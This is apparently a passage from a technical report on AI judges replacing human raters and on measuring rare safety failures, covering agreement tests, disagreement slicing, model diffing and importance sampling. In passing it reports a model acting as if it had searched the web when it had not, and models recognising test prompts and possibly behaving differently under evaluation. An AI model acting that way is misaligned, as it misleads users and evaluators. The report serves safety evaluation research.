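Classifiers could almost always identify AI judgements that contained several scores. In HelpSteer2, raters score a response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The best classifier reached an F1 of 99.8% on groups of four of these judgements, and 98.7% on reviews of conference papers, which also have five scores. On HelpSteer3, where raters give one score for how much they prefer one response to another, the best F1 was 74.0%.

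The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time:

| Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Preference scores: groups of 16 instead of single judgements | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| Preference scores: seven-point scale merged into three levels | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| Paper reviews: one score instead of five | 97.2% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2: several AI judges mixed together | 99.8% | 66.9% |

The preference scores in the first row recorded how strong each preference was, from −3 to 3. The data in the second row are closer to ordinary preference labels, and the classifier did little better than guessing on them.

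A short calculation explains why one vote is so uninformative. Let $p_{\mathrm{H}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{AI}}(x)$ be the chances that a human and an AI prefer the first response in pair $x$. If half of the votes come from each source, even a perfect classifier that knows both probabilities can be right only this often:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac12\, \mathbb{E}_x\big|p_{\mathrm{AI}}(x) - p_{\mathrm{H}}(x)\big|$$

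If humans prefer the first response 75% of the time and the AI prefers it 95% of the time, the best possible accuracy in telling whether a single vote on that pair came from a human or the AI is 60%. The difference in judgement is large, but one vote gives little evidence of it. Grouping votes helps because small clues add up when they recur across many judgements.

Grouping votes helps much less when the raters differ only on rare items. If they make opposite choices on 0.1% of pairs and the same choices on the rest, the best accuracy is 50.05% for one vote and 50.8% for a group of 16. It would rise to 82% for a group of 1,000, which would usually include at least one of the rare pairs.

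Preference votes alone therefore hide much of the difference between raters. A developer who plans to train only on votes can still ask both kinds of rater to score accuracy, safety and tone separately during the comparison, and then compare those scores. The AI judges' complexity scores on HelpSteer2 and their confidence ratings on the paper reviews were especially useful for telling the two kinds of rater apart.

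A classifier can reach high accuracy by picking up a harmless habit, such as an AI rater giving a 3 where people give a 4. Low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak. On the HelpSteer3 scores, a standard text classifier called RoBERTa reached an F1 of just 50.9%, but Li and colleagues reached 74.0% on the same labels with a better set of features. The test is also getting harder, since AI models that people rate highly on LMArena were more difficult to detect.

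### What 100 random items can miss

About 100 items are often enough for AltRA-Test. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111. But if a slice makes up 0.1% of everyday traffic, 100 items drawn at random from that traffic will include none from the slice about nine times in ten, since $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$. To test such a slice, an evaluator would again have to write the items. With three human labels on each, 100 written items would cost a few hundred dollars, or considerably more if the raters are doctors.

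Even a much larger slice can disappear inside the margin. Omar and colleagues derive the change in agreement from replacing one label in a panel of $k$. If the AI and the humans use each label equally often overall, it is

$$R_m - R_h = \frac{2\,(D_{HH} - D_{AH})}{k\, D_e}$$

where $D_{HH}$ is the rate at which two humans disagree and $D_{AH}$ is the rate at which the AI and a human disagree. Take a vote between two responses in which each wins half the time and humans disagree 25% of the time, about as often as in the Google data. Human agreement is then 0.5 and the margin is 0.05. Now let the AI judge exactly like a typical human, except that it reverses the choice on a fraction $q$ of the pairs. With three labels per item, agreement falls by $2q/3$, which stays within the margin as long as $q$ is below 7.5%. The AI could thus reverse the human judgement on every medical pair, and with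 enough items it would still pass if medical pairs were 5% of the total.

Very low human agreement causes a different problem, because the margin becomes so large that an AI labelling at random can pass. In simulations, such an AI never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including those for images, video and speech, fall below that.

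No test of this kind can reveal an error that humans and the AI share. A pass means that the AI preserves what the human raters have in common, whether or not they are right. If both prefer a long answer to a correct one, the AI passes. Omar and colleagues simulated human raters who tended to make the same mistake on the same items. AI raters that were more accurate than the humans passed every time if they shared this tendency, but only 91% of the time if they did not. Using human labels as the standard therefore slightly penalises an AI for avoiding human mistakes.

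### Testing by group and in both directions

An AI can also pass the test by siding with the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views and found that an AI that followed the larger group often passed. An AI that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if the AI was less error-prone than the humans. For developers who want to represent every group, Omar and colleagues offer a variant that repeats the test using labels from one group at a time.

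They tried it on DICES-350, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four AI judges had passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and a judge that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance.

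This variant splits the raters rather than the prompts. To find out whether an AI can replace human judgement on medical emergencies, a developer would have to run the test on emergencies alone, with at least 100 of them and several qualified raters for each.

The second variant tests for equivalence, so an AI also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This matters to a developer who wants the new labels to have the same effect on training as the old ones, since more consistent labels can alter how much training changes the policy.

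The stricter standard requires many more items. The researchers raised $c$ to 0.125 for this standard and simulated AI raters exactly as accurate as the humans, which should pass. Only 7% passed with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure is hard to interpret because it can mean that the AI is worse than the humans, that it is better, or that the sample was too small.

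## Examining the cases where two signals disagree

An AI rater that reversed the human choice on every medical pair could still pass an agreement test, but anyone who read the pairs on which it disagreed with the humans would soon notice how many were medical. In disagreement slicing, evaluators do this systematically. They collect the pairs on which two signals differ, sort them into slices and determine which signal is right in each slice.

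### The steps

1. Have human and AI raters label the same pairs of responses. Have a second group of humans label them too.
2. Keep the pairs on which the human and AI labels differ, and set half of them aside. All pairs that share a prompt go into the same half.
3. Group the pairs in the other half by topic or by some feature of the responses.
4. Describe each group in a sentence that makes a prediction, such as "if only one response refers the user to a doctor, the AI prefers the other one".
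5. Test each description on the pairs set aside, and correct for the number of descriptions.
6. Ask independent experts which response is better, or whether either choice is defensible, without telling them which label came from the AI.

Many disagreements between a human and an AI are noise, so the second group of humans provides a baseline. A pattern in the human-AI disagreements matters only if it is stronger than the patterns in disagreements between the two groups of humans.

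Suppose 40 of the pairs set aside fit the description about doctors, and the AI preferred the response without a referral in 30 of them. If the direction were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. That looks convincing for one description, but less so for the best of 50. The usual correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

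$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the $k$ descriptions with the smallest p-values. If $q$ is 0.05, no more than about 5% of accepted descriptions should be false on average. With 50 descriptions, the smallest p-value has to be 0.001 or less to pass on its own, while the third smallest can be as high as 0.003. So the description about doctors would pass only if other descriptions also had small enough p-values.

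### From the disagreements back to all pairs

Rates among the disagreements do not apply to the whole dataset. Suppose the raters label 10,000 pairs and disagree on 800. Experts review a random 200 of the 800 and find that the AI chose a dangerous response in 30. They also review 200 of the 9,200 pairs on which the raters agreed, and find that both chose a dangerous response in two. Each reviewed disagreement represents four pairs and each reviewed agreement represents 46, so the AI's overall rate of dangerous choices is

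$$\frac{30 \times 4 + 2 \times 46}{10{,}000} = 2.1\%$$

The rate among the disagreements is 15%, which is about seven times too high as an estimate of the overall rate. An evaluator who ignored the agreements would estimate an overall rate of 1.2% and miss nearly half the problem. The estimate for the agreements is also very uncertain, because finding two cases in a sample of 200 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 11 to 330 among the 9,200 agreements.

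An evaluator who only wants to know which signal makes more errors can skip the cases where the two agree. When the labels match, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in error rates.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, use a more general formula. It combines a cheap guess about every item with an expert's verdict on some of them:

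$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\Pr(S_i = 1)}\big(A_i - \hat{A}_i\big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the expert's verdict on item $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), $\hat{A}_i$ is the guess, and $S_i$ is 1 if an expert reviewed the item and 0 otherwise. The average of $\tilde{A}_i$ over all items is an unbiased estimate of the true share, as long as every item had a known chance of review. Better guesses make the estimate more precise, but even poor ones don't bias it. If every guess is zero, the formula gives the same weights as the example above.

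### Who was right on safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgements on 3,957 items with known answers, drawn from eight datasets related to overseeing AI systems. Three people recruited through Prolific judged each item, and the researchers used their most common answer.

The humans were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on about 22%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore score 78.0%.

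The researchers also give each side's accuracy on 3,163 test items, along with the accuracy of such a perfect chooser. Subtracting one from the other shows who was right in each dataset when only one side was:

| Dataset | What the rater judges | Only humans right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 10% | 4% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 15% | 15% |
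| FACTS | Factual questions | 10% | 11% |
| CulturalBench | Questions about cultures | 11% | 13% |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 17% | 24% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 16% | about 24% |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 11% | 21% |
| Diff-Aware | Questions about bias and fairness | 7% | 53% |

Sonnet has a better record than the humans in most datasets. The exception is SafeAgentBench, where a wrong answer could mean physical harm. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, the humans refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the humans accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right and the humans wrong 15 times, and the reverse happened once. A developer who replaced these humans with Sonnet would gain almost three points of average accuracy but could train a robot to accept more unsafe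 requests.

The even result on Liar's Bench also hides Sonnet's greater tendency to call reports deceptive in one group of items, where a trading agent reports to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that the humans judged correctly, and the reverse happened twice. Of the deceptive reports, Sonnet caught four that the humans missed and missed none that they caught.

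In Attune, the winner depended on how similar the two replies were. Humans won the disagreements about nearly identical replies by 42 to 25, and Sonnet won the others by 75 to 28. Grouping these pairs by topic alone might have hidden this pattern.

Shi and colleagues also tried to predict which side to trust, mostly from how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence was a poor guide partly because Sonnet could be consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, one rule rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

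So a developer still needs experts to settle the disagreements, and the experts should not see the AI's reasoning first. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet with short justifications, the raters' accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

The disagreement rates will not apply to ordinary preference data. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, and the human raters were not specialists. In Attune, "right" only means agreeing with the user who had the original conversation. Newer models may also make different mistakes.

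### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

When two labels disagree, sometimes neither is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a capable model and a careful human disagree, the text or the rating instructions are often ambiguous. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerned taxes. Thirteen language models and the three researchers answered independently, using the same written rules.

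The researchers then left out one human at a time. They called a text clear if the other two humans agreed about it and ambiguous if they disagreed. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the models matched the left-out human on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

The models also disagreed more with one another on texts where the humans were split. Nakamura and colleagues measured this as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer yes. The measure is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. In the first seven studies it averaged 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split.

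In one study, researchers rewrote the rating rules with more precise definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to that level, but two small, older models did worse with the longer rules. A developer who finds many disagreements in a slice should therefore check the rating instructions before blaming either rater.

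But ambiguity explains only some of the disagreements. In the first seven studies, two humans agreed on about 87% of texts on average. The models disagreed with the left-out human on 11% of these clear texts and 34% of the ambiguous ones, but clear texts were so much more common that they accounted for about two thirds of all such disagreements ($0.87 \times 0.11$ against $0.13 \times 0.34$). In some of the disagreements on clear texts, the left-out human disagreed with the model and both other humans, while in the rest the model disagreed with all three humans.

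These tasks were also unrelated to safety, and 100 random texts are unlikely to include many rare cases. The results are good evidence that a disagreement is not automatically an AI error, but they don't help much in judging whether a particular disagreement matters.

### Experts who disagreed about suicide

In mental health, some of the most ambiguous cases are also among the most dangerous. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented user messages. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. The study had no AI rater, so it measures only how much the experts differ from one another.

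The raters differed a great deal. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor agreement.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some risks than others. The table shows how far their scores lay from their average, in points on the five-point scale:

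| Risk in the answer | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviours | 0.461 |

The paper's abstract names suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although disagreement is marginally higher for hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but fairly small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256 points.

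Interviews suggested that much of the disagreement was over principle. One psychiatrist put avoiding direct harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The third gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries and disclaimers because few explicitly reminded the user that the answer came from an AI and not a professional. The first thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

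Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve such disputes. One expert would have to give up a defensible clinical view, and no later test could show who had been right. This limits the last step of disagreement slicing. An expert panel can identify clear errors, but when its members disagree on principle, a majority vote mostly reflects who was on the panel.

Preference labels might show less disagreement than these scores do. A psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague still ranks any two answers in the same order. But a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries has little reason to prefer one answer to another on that criterion, while a colleague who gives a mixture of 3s, 4s and 5s often does. Because the study had only three psychiatrists, who scored each answer once, we can't separate differences of principle from each person's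 own inconsistency.

### What to do with ambiguous pairs

Setting aside ambiguous pairs, where neither rater is wrong, would remove a disproportionate number of pairs about suicide, self-harm and psychosis, judging by the psychiatrists' ratings. It would also hide a real effect of changing raters.

Suppose half of a group of clinicians want an answer to a suicidal user to point straight to a crisis line, and the other half want it to keep the conversation going first. Their labels split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both kinds of answer the same score. If an AI rater prefers the crisis line 95% of the time, the gap between the scores is about 2.9, and training pushes the policy strongly towards the crisis line. Each of the AI's labels is defensible, but replacing the clinicians with the AI has changed how the policy responds to suicidal users. The developer should therefore check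 whether the AI favours one side more consistently than humans do in ambiguous cases.

Ambiguity also makes any error rate uncertain. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the rate twice, first counting all the ambiguous cases as correct and then counting them all as errors. If experts review 200 disagreements in a slice and find the AI wrong in 60, the human wrong in 50 and both choices defensible in 90, the AI's error rate among them is between 30% and 75%. When the range is this wide, the developer has to decide how the policy should behave in the ambiguous cases before choosing a rater.

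### Testing whether two models answer alike

A developer can apply the same idea to the trained policies by looking for prompts on which they behave differently. Two policies rarely word an answer identically, so the developer needs a way to decide what counts as a difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed an early statistical method. They wanted to help customers who use an open model through a cloud company find out whether the company has altered it. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from the original model ($P$) and from the company's version ($Q$). For a single prompt, the distance between the two is

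$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z, z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y, z)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers from $P$, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from $Q$, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If the two models are the same, answers are as similar across models as within one, and the distance is zero. To get a p-value, the customer shuffles the answers between the models many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

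With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as lower numerical precision or hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

The test averages the distance over all prompts, so it dilutes rare differences just as win rates do. If two policies are at distance $D$ on a share $q$ of prompts and identical elsewhere, the average distance is $qD$. Adding prompts that show no difference also reduces the noise in the average, but more slowly than it reduces the average distance. If only one of $m$ prompts shows the difference, with the same number of answers to each prompt, the ratio of signal to noise is $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller than if the evaluator tested that prompt alone, or five times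 smaller for 25 prompts. A random sample of 25 prompts would also probably include none from a rare slice.

One experiment gives some reason for optimism. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 code examples, the test usually detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Narrow training can therefore affect responses to unrelated prompts. But detecting such an effect does not show what has changed or whether it matters, and chance differences between two training runs might also be enough to make a model fail the test.

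### Describing the differences in words

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for human-readable differences between two models. Their method groups prompts by meaning and collects answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.

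A second language model then tests the hypothesis. It is given the hypothesis, a new prompt from the same group and one answer, but not which model wrote the answer. It scores how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of each model. If the scores separate the models better than chance after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the researchers accept the hypothesis. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to generate and test.

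To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and tried to recover the persona from prompts about other topics. At least one accepted hypothesis described it correctly in every run. They then applied the method to three real changes, using three sets of prompts. The table shows how many hypotheses passed on average:

| Change to the model | Personality and values | Text about people and groups | Common misconceptions |
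|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

The method found unintended side effects. After the edits, which included one about the capital of Albania, the model often brought up Albania or the Soviet Union in unrelated answers and was more willing to justify harm. A standard yes-or-no test had shown almost no change.

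The results for Harry Potter depended on the prompts. An evaluator who used only the questions about personality and values would have found no side effects, but on the prompts about people and groups, the model had become more likely to leave answers blank or get facts wrong.

Even with suitable prompts, the blind test is not sensitive to rare behaviour. It measures success as the AUC, the chance that an answer from the changed model scores higher than one from the original on the trait in question. Guessing gives 0.5. If the changed model shows a behaviour in a fraction $r$ of its answers, the original never does, and the second language model always recognises it, then

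$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

The weakest hypotheses that passed in the three case studies had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a behaviour that appears in 14% of answers. A dangerous error in 1% of answers would give an AUC of 0.505, and a hypothesis describing it would almost certainly fail at the sample sizes used in those studies. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method focuses on typical answers and may miss rare failures.

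### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

A simpler method was more sensitive in at least one case. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their method uses a language model to list the differences between the two answers to each prompt, then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. It did about as well as a more elaborate method that searches for patterns in the internal activity of a separate language model as it reads the answers.

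The researchers test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts and report two numbers. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears in either answer and a judge can say which answer shows it more. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicts. In one experiment, they compared a model with a version trained to give risky financial advice:

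| Hypothesis about the trained version | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |

An earlier way of scoring hypotheses combines frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$ as $f(2a - 1)$. This gives 0.73 for short answers and 0.034 for harmful advice. A developer who read only the top of a list ranked by this score would see the result about length and might miss the one about harmful advice, so frequency and accuracy are more useful separately.

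The method found a behaviour that appeared on 3.4% of prompts because it examined every pair of answers before grouping the differences. But it missed the main change in another model, which the researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption did appear when they asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it a real chance to appear. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the trained model and the original. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, and the difference between the models was not significant. The result was the same for another 513 suitable prompts found among nearly 20,000 real ones, so adding more prompts of this kind would not have exposed the change.

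### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

All these methods work only if a model produces the behaviour. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this by calculating how likely each model is to write each word in existing text. It combines these probabilities with a numerical representation of the word's context, and trains a small neural network to find up to 3,000 recurring features. A language model then describes the features on which the two models differ, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were".

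The researchers applied this to 80 million words and several Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. Models of the same size from the two families predicted the text almost equally well on average, yet comparing them produced the most features. Many concerned formatting, such as tabs, quotation marks and commas. The researchers then counted eight strings in 500 freely generated texts from each of two models to check whether such features also appear in what the models write. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the text of the model that had predicted them better.

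BehaviorBox can detect when two models give different probabilities to a very unlikely word. It keeps a feature if the typical probability differs between the models by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7, so a word with a probability of 0.01% under one model and 0.03% under the other would qualify. A developer could use the same idea to compare how likely two policies are to write a known dangerous answer, without sampling thousands of answers.

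However, the method can only find a dangerous answer that is already in the text. It also excludes features with fewer than ten examples, and a rare kind of emergency might not get one of the 3,000 features, which have to cover everything else in the text too. Tjuatja and Neubig did not look for safety problems, so it is unclear how well the method would find them.

### Choosing prompts for the comparison

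Any of these methods can miss a difference that few of its prompts or texts involve. Developers can look for better prompts in the slices where the human and AI raters disagreed. If the AI rater prefers medical answers without a referral, the developer can write several hundred medical questions for which a referral matters, put them to the policies trained on each signal, and compare the answers prompt by prompt. Both kinds of rater can then label the new answers.

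Examining the cases where two signals disagree will not help with subjects missing from the original pairs or with dangerous answers that a policy gives only rarely. For the missing subjects, specialists have to write the prompts themselves.

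## Measuring behaviour that is rare or severe

A test of several hundred answers usually misses a failure that occurs once in 10,000. To compare two policies on such failures, a developer needs either far more answers or a method that makes the failures easier to observe.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy's true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance that $n$ answers include none is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is

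$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 300 answers with no failures puts the failure rate below about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such answers. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter, that the answers are independent, and that the evaluator recognises every failure.

Developers sometimes report that they observed zero failures without giving the upper limit on the true failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini showed no failures in 2,800 runs. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.11%.

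In their main example, they trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The original and trained models each typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to find out that it had. Likewise, two policies trained on different signals could each give 2,000 answers without a mistake, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other.

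The number of answers needed from each policy to detect a difference between failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_A + p_B)}{(p_B - p_A)^2}$$

Detecting that model B fails in 0.2% of answers and model A in 0.1% takes about 23,500 answers from each model. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about 235,000 from each. No number of answers can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the developer also has to choose a margin for rare failures in advance, meaning the largest difference in failure rates that will still count as equal.

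### Everyday traffic and difficult prompts

OpenAI has tested models on this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI judge then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most were very rare. In real use, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden content about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in 4.6.

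With about 700,000 replies, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of them. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Tests of difficult prompts produce failures much faster, but they can misrepresent how often failures happen in real use. OpenAI's difficult prompts are real ones that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in only seven. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, content that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, while failures on the difficult prompts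 rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Three of the six wrong predictions concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Averaged over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model.

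### Oversampling and reweighting

Williams and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches in future, which is to test more of the prompts likely to cause failures and then correct for having done so. In the simplest version, the evaluator measures the failure rate $\hat p_s$ in each slice separately and weights it by the slice's share $q_s$ of everyday traffic:

$$\hat p = \sum_s q_s\,\hat p_s$$

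Suppose medical emergencies make up 0.1% of a model's traffic. An evaluator tests the model on 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 ordinary prompts, and finds 20 harmful answers to the emergencies and none to the ordinary prompts. The failure rate in emergencies is 2%, but emergencies add only $0.001 \times 2\% = 0.002\%$ to the overall failure rate, or two harmful answers per 100,000 prompts.

Oversampling emergency prompts gives a good estimate of the failure rate on those prompts, which is what a developer needs to compare two signals in emergencies. It does not show that the rest of the traffic is safe. The overall rate is still uncertain, because 1,000 ordinary prompts answered without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

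An evaluator can also vary the sampling prompt by prompt. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school mathematics problems, creating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. If $P(z)$ is the normal probability of drawing version $z$ and $Q(z)$ is the probability under the new sampling plan, each wrong answer counts as $w(z) = P(z)/Q(z)$ of a failure. Over $N$ runs drawn from the plan, the estimated failure rate is

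$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{sum of } w(z) \text{ over all wrong answers}}{N}$$

The method draws some versions of a problem at random, finds which names and numbers go with wrong answers, draws versions containing them more often, and repeats. To correct for the uneven sampling, a failure on a version sampled 50 times as often as normal counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method worked because the errors were concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7.

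In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. It also found differences between models that a normal benchmark would score as equal. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%.

Safety failures are harder to sample this way because a message from someone in distress, unlike a mathematics problem, has no known answer and no short list of numbers to vary. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. If the sampling plan almost never draws some kind of prompt, a single failure on that kind of prompt gets a very large weight, so the researchers always mix in some ordinary samples.

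A model may also recognise that a prompt was written for a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Evaluators who write their own emergency prompts should therefore make them look like real messages.

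### Asking the same question many times

Even a well-chosen prompt reveals little if the evaluator takes only one answer. The table gives results for four of the models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, as the share of the 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
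| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama and Qwen each failed on about five of the 313 requests. With repeated answers, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. A developer comparing two policies could therefore see a tie with one answer per prompt, and could pick the wrong policy as the safer one with a few hundred.

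The two columns differ in how the model chose its words as well as in the number of answers. It always chose the most likely next word for the single answer, but chose with some randomness for the 10,000. The second column also does not show how often a model gives harmful answers, because a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful answer or 5,000.

Mistakes by the AI judge matter more with so many answers to each request. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that drew only safe answers would appear to have drawn a harmful one. OLMo's result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, because even if every one of OLMo's failures was a false alarm, the judge would have flagged only about one safe answer in 50,000. Errors at that rate could not explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

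The wording of a request can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to divide it between new prompts, new wordings and repeated answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for choosing which prompts to run more times after a first, shallow test.

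### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. The same researchers reduced the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

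Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is one of $k$ answers. The probability of that answer is $p$ under the model being tested and $q$ under the less safe version. The value of $h$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the formula Kim and colleagues use for prompts, applied to answers.

For example, suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The model being tested gives it once in 10,000 times, and the less safe version gives it one time in five. Of 500 answers from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$ of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the tested model is $100 \times 0.0005/500$, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator had taken 500 answers from the tested model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

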